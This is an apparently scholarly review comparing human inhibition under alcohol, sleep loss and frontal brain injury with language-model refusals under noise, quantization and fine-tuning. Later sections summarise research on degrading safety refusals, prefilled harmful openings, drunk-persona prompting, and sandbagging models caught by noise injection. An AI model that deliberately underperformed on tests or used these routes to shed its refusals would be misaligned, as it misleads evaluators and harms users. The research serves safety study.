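Road-safety campaigns often compare tired drivers with drunk ones. The comparison comes largely from *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), in which Dawson and Reid tested 40 people on a hand-eye coordination task, once while they stayed awake and once while they drank. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and after 24 hours, about as badly as at 0.10%.

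Alcohol and sleep loss could produce equal scores on one task for different reasons, just as a sprained wrist and missing glasses might impair hand-eye coordination equally. If instead both weakened a single process, the number of hours awake that impaired performance as much as a given dose of alcohol on one task should do so on every other task.

Lamond and Dawson came closer to this test in *Quantifying the performance impairment associated with fatigue* (1999). They compared 28 hours awake with drinking to a blood alcohol concentration of up to 0.10% in 22 people, using several tasks, including one on reasoning about sentences. Depending on the task, impairment after 20 to 25 hours awake matched that at the highest alcohol level. This range is narrow enough to be compatible with a single underlying process, especially as alertness also changes with the time of day. However, alcohol worsened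 performance on all but one task, while wakefulness significantly worsened only four of the six measures. The experiment also had no stop-signal task, so it can't show whether the match extends to inhibition.

Alcohol and sleep loss may differ more in how steady the impairment is. A drinker's blood alcohol changes little over a few minutes, whereas a sleepy person can be alert for one signal and miss the next. Two people with the same average response speed could therefore have different problems, since one might respond a little late every time while the other is usually on time but occasionally very late. A fairer comparison would use an alcohol dose and a number of hours awake that slow the same people equally on average, then measure lapses, stopping and timed reasoning separately.

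## Does frontal brain injury impair inhibition and spare reasoning?

Alcohol and sleep loss affect the whole brain, whereas a stroke, tumour or wound can destroy one part and leave the rest working. Patients with such damage therefore offer a more direct test of whether inhibition has its own mechanism.

### Phineas Gage and patients with normal IQs

The belief that frontal injury removes restraint but spares the intellect draws heavily on the case of Phineas Gage, the foreman of a railway crew in Vermont. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, later wrote that Gage, once capable and well-balanced, had become fitful, profane and impatient, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

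The evidence for this story is limited. Harlow published that description in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. The surgeon Henry Bigelow, who examined Gage about a year after the accident, thought he had recovered in body and mind. Gage later drove stagecoaches in Chile for several years, which the psychologist Malcolm Macmillan took as a sign that he had regained much of his self-control. Nobody examined his brain after he died, and researchers who have reconstructed the rod's path from his skull disagree about whether it damaged the right frontal lobe as well as the left. Nobody tested his reasoning, but Harlow thought it was impaired and called Gage "a child in his intellectual capacity".

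Later studies tested patients' IQ. In 1963 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that after surgeons removed much of one frontal lobe, patients kept sorting cards by an old rule when the rule changed, although their IQ scores held up. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio described EVR, an accountant who scored well above average on IQ tests after an operation on a tumour beneath his frontal lobes. After the operation he lost his savings in a business venture that his family had warned him against, and he divorced twice. But he could also spend hours choosing a restaurant, which is hard to explain as a failure of inhibition.

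### What the IQ tests missed

John Duncan, a Cambridge neuroscientist, objected that these IQ tests were the wrong measure. The Wechsler tests, which most clinics used, average scores on many subtests, several of which, such as vocabulary, depend on knowledge learned long before the injury. Someone may still be able to define "hazardous" when they can no longer work out an unfamiliar problem. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* (Kopp, Maldonado and colleagues, 2019), Milner's paper does not name its IQ test, but it was probably an early Wechsler scale, and those scales gave particularly little weight to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

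In 1995 Duncan and two colleagues compared patients' Wechsler scores with their scores on the Culture Fair test, which uses only problems about unfamiliar shapes. Three patients with frontal damage did much worse on the Culture Fair test, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not. In a larger study, *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues found the same kind of loss in 44 frontal patients. A reading test suggested that before the damage, the patients had nearly the same average IQ as 33 healthy people, about 110. On the Culture Fair test, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy group 104.

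In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) tested whether this loss is specific to the frontal lobes. They gave 12 matrix puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only the 146 patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and among them, those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. The study excluded anyone with gross problems of language or perception, so the frontal patients probably understood the task and could see the shapes.

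The areas that mattered most included the right inferior frontal cortex, which Aron and colleagues regard as the brake on action. This is a problem for the view that inhibition and reasoning depend on separate mechanisms, since an injury to the supposed brake may often damage reasoning too. But the region is large, and different parts of it could support the two abilities. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) also links other kinds of reasoning to the right frontal lobe.

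Not every study agrees. Cipolotti and colleagues cite work by Tranel and colleagues in which frontal patients did no worse on a Wechsler matrix test than patients with damage elsewhere. Duncan's theory places fluid intelligence in a network of frontal and parietal areas that many different tasks activate, but in Cipolotti and colleagues' own study, damage to that network did not predict puzzle scores. This result counts against part of the theory, but the comparison was weak because only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network.

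If anything, studies like these understate how much reasoning frontal patients lose. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* describes 78 patients its researchers had to leave out. Sixty of them completed few or no tests because they could not cope with the testing, and most of those 60 had very large frontal injuries.

### The search for the stopping area

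The best-known evidence that frontal injury impairs stopping comes from *Stop-signal inhibition disrupted by damage to right inferior frontal gyrus in humans* (Aron, Fletcher and colleagues, 2003). The researchers gave a stop-signal task, with a beep as the signal, to 18 patients with right frontal lobe damage and 16 healthy people. Stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) averaged 239 ms in the patients and 189 ms in the healthy group. The researchers also measured how much of five frontal regions each patient had lost. Patients with more damage to the right inferior frontal cortex were slower to stop, with a correlation of 0.83. Damage to two other regions also correlated with SSRT, but not after the researchers controlled for damage to the right inferior frontal cortex.

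The patients were also slower to respond on ordinary trials, taking 582 ms compared with 472 ms for healthy people. That is 23% longer, and their SSRT was 26% longer, so the averages look like even slowing. The case for a specific loss of inhibition depends on the correlation of 0.83 between SSRT and damage to the right inferior frontal cortex. The same damage had almost no correlation with the speed of ordinary responses (0.14). With 18 patients, the true correlation with SSRT could plausibly be as low as 0.6, which would still be substantial.

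Floden and Stuss thought that some of Aron's patients might have slowed down on purpose to make stopping easier. In *Inhibitory Control is Slowed in Patients with Right Superior Medial Frontal Damage*, they first timed 22 patients on a block without stop signals, then encouraged them to keep up that speed once the signals began. Seven patients were unusually slow to stop. Five of the seven had damage near the top of the right frontal lobe's inner surface, in an area that includes the pre-supplementary motor area. Only one of the five patients with right inferior frontal damage was unusually slow to stop. Floden and Stuss suggest that the inner area stops fast responses, and that the inferior frontal area matters more when people have time to prepare.

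Studies of go/no-go errors implicate other regions. Picton and colleagues found more false alarms after damage to the upper inner part of the *left* frontal lobe. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, tested 12 patients with damage to the left counterpart of Aron's region. The patients gave more false alarms than healthy people when half the letters were no-go signals, and the gap widened when only a tenth were, which made pressing more habitual. They missed fewer than 1% of go signals, so the impairment was fairly specific to withholding a response. However, they were also slower to respond, and many had damage to the insula, a neighbouring part of the cortex.

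Some of these contradictions may be due to chance, because most of the groups were small. Yeung, Tsuchida and Fellows (2021) offer another explanation in *Causal Prefrontal Contributions to Stop-Signal Task Performance in Humans*. They conclude that several prefrontal regions contribute to the task in different ways, so a slow SSRT is weak evidence of where the damage is.

One of those contributions may be noticing the stop signal. In *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation of inhibitory control*, Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022) repeated Aron's experiment with enough trials to estimate how often the stop process never started. This happened on 16% of stop trials in 16 patients with right inferior frontal damage, compared with 3% in healthy people and 2% in patients with damage elsewhere. By the usual calculation, SSRT was 76 ms longer in the patients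 with right inferior frontal damage than in healthy people. Accounting for the trials on which stopping never started reduced the difference to about 35 ms, most of which Choo and colleagues attribute to slower perception of the signal.

Choo and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. When a stop signal appeared, brief bursts of rhythmic activity over the frontal cortex became more frequent in healthy people but not in the patients. Whenever a burst did occur in the patients, the usual activity over the motor areas followed, so the mechanism that carries out a stop seems to have survived. Choo and colleagues describe the problem as one of attention, but their model can't distinguish a patient who misses the signal from one who notices it and fails to send the command to stop. Failing to send the command would still be a failure of inhibition in the ordinary sense.

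### Does lost fluid intelligence explain lost inhibition?

The Hayling test asks people to suppress a word, which is closer to holding back a remark than a stopping task is. The examiner reads a sentence with its last word missing, such as "The captain stayed with the sinking...". In the first part of the test, people complete the sentence sensibly, with "ship", and in the second they have to give an unrelated word, such as "table". Frontal patients often give the obvious word or a related one. Among people in the 2022 puzzle study who also took this test, patients with frontal damage averaged 3.9 on its suppression scale, compared with 6.0 for healthy people and 5.8 for patients with damage elsewhere.

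Suppression may not be the only difficulty in the Hayling test. *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates* explains that healthy people often name objects in the room, which means they hardly have to think about the sentence. Without this strategy, a person has to resist the expected word, such as "ship", and search for a replacement each time. *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions* (Cipolotti, Healy and colleagues, 2015) therefore distinguishes failure to find a strategy from failure to suppress the expected word. Fluid intelligence tests partly measure the ability to devise a strategy for a new task, so a poor Hayling score may partly reflect poor reasoning.

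Roca and colleagues tested this directly by comparing patients with healthy people of equal fluid intelligence. The patients' deficit on the card-sorting test disappeared, and their deficit in verbal fluency (the number of words they could produce beginning with a given letter) was no longer significant. Deficits on the Hayling test and a short go/no-go test remained in a second experiment, with 21 patients and 25 healthy people.

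A rough calculation shows why the results differ. In the first experiment, the patients' fluid intelligence was 0.80 standard deviations below that of healthy people. If this were the only cause of their other deficits, each should be about:

expected loss = 0.80 × correlation between the test and fluid intelligence

The table applies this to five of the tests, on the assumption that the patients in the second experiment had lost as much fluid intelligence as those in the first.

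| Test | Correlation with fluid intelligence | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Verbal fluency | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Go/no-go | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Hayling, second part | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Explaining proverbs | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.27 |

Patients' lower fluid intelligence accounts for nearly all of their deficit in card sorting, but only about a third of their deficit on the two inhibition tests. Measurement error in the Culture Fair test would make the deficits predicted from fluid intelligence too small, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Healthy people's almost perfect go/no-go scores are a more serious problem, because fluid intelligence might matter little at that level and much more to someone who is struggling. The correlation would then understate its effect. The go/no-go test was also crude. On each of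 ten trials, the examiner tapped a table once or twice, and the patient had to copy a single tap and ignore a double one.

The remaining losses extended beyond inhibition. The largest in the table was in explaining proverbs, and patients also did worse than expected from their fluid intelligence at dividing 15 minutes among five jobs and at recognising when a character in a story had said something tactless. People who did badly on one of these tests tended to do badly on the others. Patients with more damage to the front of the right frontal lobe had larger average shortfalls. Roca and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that frontal patients lose more than fluid intelligence, but only weak evidence that the additional loss is in inhibition.

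Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, found a different result for fluency. Their frontal patients still produced fewer words than healthy people after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, and were still slower on the Stroop task. But these patients had lost only 0.46 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, so that loss could explain less of their impairment.

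Patients with frontal damage also break the rules of tests. Cipolotti, Molenberghs and colleagues (2020), in *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, studied 53 patients who had to list words beginning with a given letter and draw designs from four straight lines that joined dots. A scribble, or a line that ended in empty space, counted as rule breaking if the patient had clearly understood the rule. These errors were more common after damage to the left anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and to nearby fibres that connect the two hemispheres.

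This looks like a loss of restraint without a loss of understanding, and the patients' fluid intelligence was not significantly lower than that of healthy people. But about half of the patients had taken a Wechsler test instead of matrix puzzles, so the comparison could have missed the kind of loss Duncan described. Cipolotti and colleagues suggest that damage to the cingulate cortex left patients less able to notice or resolve a conflict between the rule and what they were about to do. However, when they later studied the Stroop task, which is supposed to depend on the same ability, they found no sign that the cingulate cortex was necessary.

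### Damage underneath and damage at the side

Many of the patients in these studies had damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. EVR's injury was mainly to the orbital cortex, just above the eyes, and the ventromedial cortex, nearer the midline. Bownds (2012) quotes the results of a study of 344 patients that distinguished the functions of these areas. Response inhibition, task switching and handling conflict were associated with the dorsolateral cortex, high on the outer side, and the anterior cingulate. Choosing between options by their value was associated with the orbital and ventromedial cortex and the very front of the brain.

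On this evidence, patients like EVR may behave badly because they misjudge the consequences of their actions, even though they could stop themselves if they saw a reason to. Five patients in Swick and colleagues' experiment had orbital and ventromedial damage on both sides, and they wrongly pressed no more often than healthy people, even when pressing was highly habitual. Someone with this kind of injury might therefore pass both a stopping test and a reasoning test and still ruin their life. The common view that frontal injury impairs inhibition and spares reasoning would then be half wrong, because inhibition as measured in the laboratory would be spared too.

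The division is imperfect. Cipolotti and colleagues' 2015 study linked both orbital and lateral damage to problems on the Hayling test. The front of the brain also seems to matter for some reasoning, since *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes patients with damage there who struggled with both everyday problems and analogies.

Blows to the head often bruise the orbital cortex, but they also tear connections throughout the brain, which makes them a poor test of any one region. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues gave 34 people with traumatic brain injuries a task much like the digit task that Bensmann and colleagues later used with alcohol. The patients gave more false alarms than healthy people. Floden and Stuss cite this as impaired inhibition, but Robertson and colleagues saw it as drifting attention. Relatives also tended to report more lapses of attention in daily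 life for patients who made more errors.

Penetrating wounds cause more localized damage. Barbey, Colom and colleagues studied 182 veterans with such wounds in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function revealed by lesion mapping*. Poor scores for general intelligence and executive function were both associated with damage to a left-hemisphere network that included parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. This does not suggest a clean separation between the two. The researchers used a Wechsler test, whose verbal subtests may partly explain why the left side mattered so much.

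Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and people who have it often become tactless or impulsive early on. In 2011 Hornberger and colleagues compared 14 such patients with 15 who had Alzheimer's disease. Those with frontotemporal dementia made more errors on the Hayling test, and their carers reported more disinhibited behaviour. Both measures correlated with shrinkage of the orbital cortex, an unusual agreement between a laboratory test and daily behaviour.

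However, these patients' reasoning is not intact. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) reviews the group's earlier work on the disease, in which lower fluid intelligence again explained the whole deficit in card sorting and verbal fluency. The patients also played a gambling game in which some packs of cards pay well at first but lose money over time. Lower fluid intelligence did not explain their choices in this game, although it had in people with other frontal injuries. Roca and colleagues think the difference is due to how much ventromedial cortex the disease destroys.

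### What a double dissociation would need

Frontal injury does not generally spare reasoning, and the claim that it does rests largely on tests that could not detect the loss. There is better evidence that some patients do worse on inhibition tests than their fluid intelligence predicts, and that damage to the orbital and ventromedial cortex can disrupt conduct far more than it affects test scores. Neither finding establishes a separate mechanism for inhibition. That would also require evidence of patients who reason badly but can still inhibit their responses.

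There is limited evidence that such patients exist. In the study that had to leave out 78 people, the remaining frontal patients scored below healthy people on fluid intelligence but not significantly below them on the Stroop task. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) found something closer to a double dissociation in 176 patients. Those with left frontal damage did worse than those with right frontal damage on the Stroop task but better on matrix puzzles.

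But both groups of patients did worse than healthy people on both tests. The tests also differ in material, since the Stroop task uses words and matrix puzzles use shapes. An earlier study by the same researchers found that left frontal damage impaired a verbal reasoning test and right frontal damage impaired matrix puzzles. The crossed pattern may reflect the difference between words and shapes more than the difference between inhibition and reasoning. Researchers would have to test both abilities with both words and shapes in the same patients to rule this out.

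Two patients with opposite impairments would be convincing evidence that brain injury can impair inhibition and reasoning separately, but such a pair would be hard to find. The first would begin the stopping process on nearly every stop trial but complete it slowly, respond at normal speed on go trials, and solve as many new puzzles as before the injury. The second would stop normally but fail the puzzles. In both patients, the gap between the stopping and puzzle scores would have to be larger than in almost any healthy person, and it would have to appear again on a second day with new puzzles. If patients with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex stopped slowly on these tests only when they also missed stop signals or reasoned poorly, that region would no longer be a good candidate for a separate inhibitory mechanism.

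## Does general disturbance remove a network's refusals before its reasoning?

Adding random noise to a language model is probably the closest counterpart to giving a person alcohol, because the noise reaches the whole network and isn't chosen for its effect on refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025), Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz added random numbers to the activations of several models with publicly available weights. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. Deeper safety training gave no extra protection.

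The two findings are hard to compare, although together they resemble the popular picture of a drunk person. The 27% is the largest increase, not a typical one, and a reasoning test can detect damage only if it is hard enough. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) shows how much an easy test can miss. Models read a sentence while noise disturbed their activations, then answered questions such as whether the sentence was in English. Without noise, all but one model correctly said yes at least 98% of the time, and for most models that figure fell only slightly as the noise approached its strongest level.

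The result for deeper safety training is more surprising. Qi and colleagues argued that refusals are fragile because safety training shapes little more than the first few words of a reply. If that were the only reason, training that reaches further into the reply should have helped.

### Refusal and ability at the same noise level

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured refusal and ability at each level of disturbance in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They added noise to the model's weights or activations, or rounded its numbers heavily by storing each in only 4 bits. Two other models judged the replies to harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier checks for the harmful behaviour requested, while Llama Guard checks whether the reply is unsafe. All figures are percentages, and ability is the average score on 11 tests.

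| Disturbance | Ability | Harmful (HarmBench) | Unsafe (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Weight noise, strongest | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
| Activation noise, weakest | 65.0 | 14.2 | 12.0 |
| Activation noise, strongest | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

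Ability and refusal got worse together. With the weakest weight noise, the ability score fell by three points, or 4.2% of its starting value. Harmful replies became more than a third more common, but the share of harmless replies fell by a similar proportion to the ability score, 4.5%. With the strongest weight noise, the ability score fell by 12%, while the share of harmless replies fell by 7% according to the HarmBench classifier and by 15% according to Llama Guard, so whether ability or refusal declined more depends on the classifier.

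The judges disagree most under the strongest activation noise, perhaps because a disturbed model can fail to refuse without giving a useful answer. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that strong noise removed refusals in some models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, but the replies were broken or off-topic rather than harmful. Counting only missing refusals would have made these models look disinhibited when they were closer to incoherent.

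### Lower numerical precision

Rounding is the most common disturbance in practice, because people who run models on laptops and phones usually use 4-bit copies. Several recent studies have measured refusal and ability in such copies. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested two small Qwen models, and *QuantiBias* (2026) tested a much larger one at precisions down to about one bit per weight. These are the results for each model's coarsest copy, in per cent:

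| Model | Ability, before → after | Response to harmful requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | Coding 41.5 → 9.2; exam 42.6 → 23.2 | Fulfilled 56.7 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | Exam 71.6 → 67.3 | Fulfilled 14.7 → 19.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, about 1 bit | Exam 95.2 → 87.7 | Refused 98 → 98 |

The largest model showed the reverse of the drunk pattern. Its exam errors became more than two and a half times as common, yet it refused directly harmful requests as often as before. In the *Alignment-Weighted DPO* experiment, too, a model reasoned much worse but still refused. Both results are hard to explain if refusal always fails first. Still, QuantiBias found that social bias in the largest model's free writing increased before its exam scores fell, so some trained behaviour was more fragile than refusal.

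The smallest model lost its refusals and its coherence together. Agnihotri and colleagues classed a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The share of incoherent replies to harmful requests rose from 3% to 42%. Since the judge counted 77.6% of replies as fulfilling the request, at least about a fifth of all replies must have been incoherent but still counted as fulfilling it. The true rise in usable harmful answers was probably smaller than the table suggests.

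The 4-billion-parameter model is the most interesting case because it stayed coherent. Rounded to 4 bits, it followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before (82.3% against 83.3%), but its rate of compliance with requests to deceive rose by 11 percentage points. It also fulfilled 13 more harmful requests out of 300, which could be chance. Two gentler forms of rounding slightly reduced the number of harmful requests it fulfilled.

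*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger selective losses. In nine of its 51 combinations of model and precision, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of the model's text held steady or improved. But "quality" here meant similarity to reference texts, so a model could keep its score and still reason badly. Rounding also left the refusal direction nearly unchanged in the copies that Kadadekar examined, including some that refused far less, so the rounding had not simply erased that direction.

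### Rounding compared with random errors

Rounding a network's weights seems to affect refusal more than random noise does. In Liu and colleagues' table, rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered ability by 2.5 points, slightly less than the weakest noise of either kind did. But it increased harmful replies on the HarmBench measure by 10 points, while that noise increased them by about 4.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this directly. A 4-bit copy is the original model plus a small rounding error in each weight. Kaya built other copies with errors of the same size but in a different pattern. Some had the real errors in shuffled order, others had random numbers in their place, and one had the sign of every error reversed.

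Two models changed their behaviour at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the answer's first eight tokens, but Llama-3.2-3B, which generated its own opening words, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
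| Rounding to 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors had almost no effect on refusal, though they should have weakened it if refusal were simply more fragile than everything else. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse their effect, though neither reversal was clear on its own, and making the real errors larger or smaller changed the effect roughly in proportion. At half strength, the real errors barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text but made it comply 5.8 points less often. Refusal did change before general ability here, but it increased. The full 4-bit copy also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become more discerning.

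The individual copies behind this average differed widely. Among Llama's six shuffled and random versions, the changes ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a researcher who tried only one random disturbance could have reported either a loss of restraint or a gain. Results from rounding are just as inconsistent. Kadadekar found that the AWQ rounding method reduced refusals in Llama-3.2-3B by 23 points, whereas Kaya, using different prompts, found no clear change with AWQ in the same model.

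Kaya's random errors were also mild. Liu and colleagues' weakest weight noise raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 26%. Kaya's 4-bit rounding raised it by roughly 4% in Llama and 15% in Qwen, and the random errors did similar or slightly more damage. Perhaps refusal survives small random errors but not larger ones. Kaya didn't test reasoning, so the study can't show whether it would have failed before refusal did.

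### Requests near the boundary

Refusals may also be lost because they were close decisions to begin with. By the margin formula used earlier for people, noise should mostly change close decisions, whether or not they involve safety, and many refusals do seem to be close. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models and varied only the settings that control random word choice. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, a model refused under some settings and complied under others. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate barely moved.

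Kaya also cites work by Razan and Shivam, who found that rounding broke the refusals a model had held most weakly. The same thing happens outside refusal. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model had given its preferred answer a probability below 70% on about a sixth of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the answers that changed under various kinds of rounding. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found something similar in reward models, which score replies during training. At least 89% of the decisions that changed had margins smaller than twice the typical noise.

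These results suggest that refusals may be lost without being especially fragile, but the formula doesn't fully explain the changes. When *The Vulnerability Window* applied the formula to models acting as judges, it predicted that one 4-bit model would change 23.6% of its decisions, but the model changed 37.6%. Some of those decisions had margins wide enough that random noise should almost never have reversed them. Razan and Shivam also found that treating rounding as random noise underestimated how many decisions it would change.

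The same noise can look like disinhibition in one model and caution in another, depending on how often each model refused before. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, nearly every change must be a lost refusal because few replies are left that could become refusals, whereas a model that refuses half of them can change in both directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found changes in both directions when it lowered the precision of the cache, where a model stores results for earlier tokens to reuse while writing. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 77% of 320 harmful requests, up from 65%. About 25 refusals became compliant replies, while about 61 compliant replies became refusals.

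At 2 bits, however, the same model refused only 35% of the requests. Gemma-2-9B refused about 72% at 3 bits, almost the same as without rounding, but 13% at 2 bits. Noise that pushed decisions equally in both directions could lower refusals to about half, but not to 13%. One possible reason is that a refusal has to open in a particular way, and a badly disturbed model can produce almost anything else. Another is that strong disturbance releases a tendency to comply. Telling the two apart would require measuring how many of the new replies were coherent and harmful.

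### Harmless training and long conversations

The effects of further training on harmless data better support the idea of a fragile added layer. People often train a general model on their own data to improve it at a particular job. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), it is well established that this can remove safety behaviour even when the data contain nothing harmful. If the model improves at its new job while losing refusals, the loss is at least partly selective.

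But such training differs from random noise because in most harmless examples the model does what the user asks, which may strengthen the habit of complying. It would then resemble practising a prepotent response more than drinking. The direction of the change also matters. *AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, compares the weights of safe and unsafe models to find the direction that separates them. It reports that changes at right angles to that direction quickly damaged safety, and it describes the safe region as a narrow basin. By contrast, Kaya cites work by Peng and colleagues in which small enough random changes to the weights left a model's average safety intact.

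Very long conversations are a looser counterpart of fatigue, because they give the model more text to process without changing its weights. They can still reduce ability, as in Patel and colleagues' Stroop experiment, where models that did well on short lists of words failed on long ones. If a model stops refusing late in a conversation, researchers therefore need to test its reasoning equally late before they call the loss selective. They also need to fill the conversation with harmless, unrelated text, because a long series of examples in which an assistant complies would teach the model to comply, in addition to any effect of length.

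### Noise that brings out hidden abilities

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes adding random noise to the weights of models that had been instructed or trained to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The models often did considerably better. A model can't learn anything from random noise, so the noise had probably removed something that was holding the scores down. This is the closest thing in networks to Anstie's theory of drunken excitement, in which weakening one function lets another show.

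A later test was less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used two versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The measure was the improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. A model that scored 50% without noise would therefore reach about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. Because the formula takes the best of several attempts, chance can push the ratio above 1 even when noise has no real benefit.

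The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, but it was not consistent across tasks, and the researchers called the method unreliable. In models that only had instructions to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise may disrupt a written instruction more easily than behavior trained into the weights. That would weaken the comparison with refusal, since developers train refusal into the weights too.

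### Imitating drunkenness

Language models made to write like drunk people also refuse fewer harmful requests. This is imitation rather than disturbance, because a model trained on many descriptions of drunk people can reproduce their behavior while its computations work normally. If such a model is indiscreet, that is better evidence of how people describe drunkenness than of how damage affects a network.

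Telling a model to act drunk also affects more than its refusals. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, 100 multiple-choice science questions with a sentence casting it as drunk. It answered 10% correctly, compared with 45% with a sober instruction. Much of the loss came from answers that never gave a letter, which numbered 60 with the drunk prompt and 21 with the sober one. Doudkin found that the model often began reasoning correctly and then trailed off. But among the answers that did include a letter, only 25% were right with the drunk prompt, compared with 57% with the sober one.

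### A test that could decide

Shahani and colleagues' result and the return of hidden abilities fit the idea that late training adds something unusually fragile. Kaya's random errors, the unstable verdicts on borderline prompts and the large Qwen model's steady refusals fit the narrow-margin explanation better, since a model with wide margins should keep refusing while its exam scores fall. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to apply the same disturbance to refusal and several other abilities that start from the same error rate.

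Equal error rates are not quite enough, because errors add up over many steps, as in the earlier 20-step puzzle. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 20% of harmful requests, each settled in one step, and fails 20% of reasoning problems that take 12 independent steps. Increasing the noise by half would raise wrongful compliance to 29% and reasoning failures to 64%. General noise should therefore impair long reasoning before refusal. Shahani and colleagues' finding is thus more striking than it first appears, unless the models could notice and correct their mistakes as they wrote. The comparison should include one-step problems as well as longer ones.

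As in the alcohol experiment proposed earlier, some of the one-step problems should have a tempting wrong answer. Judges should sort replies to harmful requests into refusals, coherent harmful answers and nonsense. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the network had become more likely to comply or refuse in general.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which compares damaged models with people who have lost language after brain injury, gives a good reason to disturb a network by adding random noise to its weights. Experimenters can increase noise in small steps, whereas setting activations to zero tends to make a model fail completely. Randomly pruning connections resembles brain injury more than intoxication, because it permanently removes part of the network. Kaya's six random versions gave very different answers,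 which suggests using dozens at every noise level.

If refusal is a fragile added layer, coherent harmful answers should increase in most of those versions before the model gets worse at any kind of one-step problem. If narrow margins fully explain the loss of refusals, refusals and accuracy on the one-step problems should decline together. If the model loses refusals and falls for tempting wrong answers at the same rate, while its other answers stay correct, it has become worse at overriding habits in general, much as Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network would predict.

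## Does recognition of the rule survive when restraint fails?

A model that stops refusing under noise may no longer detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and comply anyway. The same two explanations are possible for people who are drunk or brain-injured. They supposedly still know the rules they break, and if so, the failure must come between knowing a rule and acting on it.

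### Patients who repeat an instruction and do not follow it

*An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal Arachnoidal Endothelioma* (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964) describes a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes. The researchers asked her to tap twice whenever the examiner tapped once. She repeated the instruction correctly, tapped once, and said she had done it right. When they asked what her task was, she answered, "When you tap once, I tap twice".

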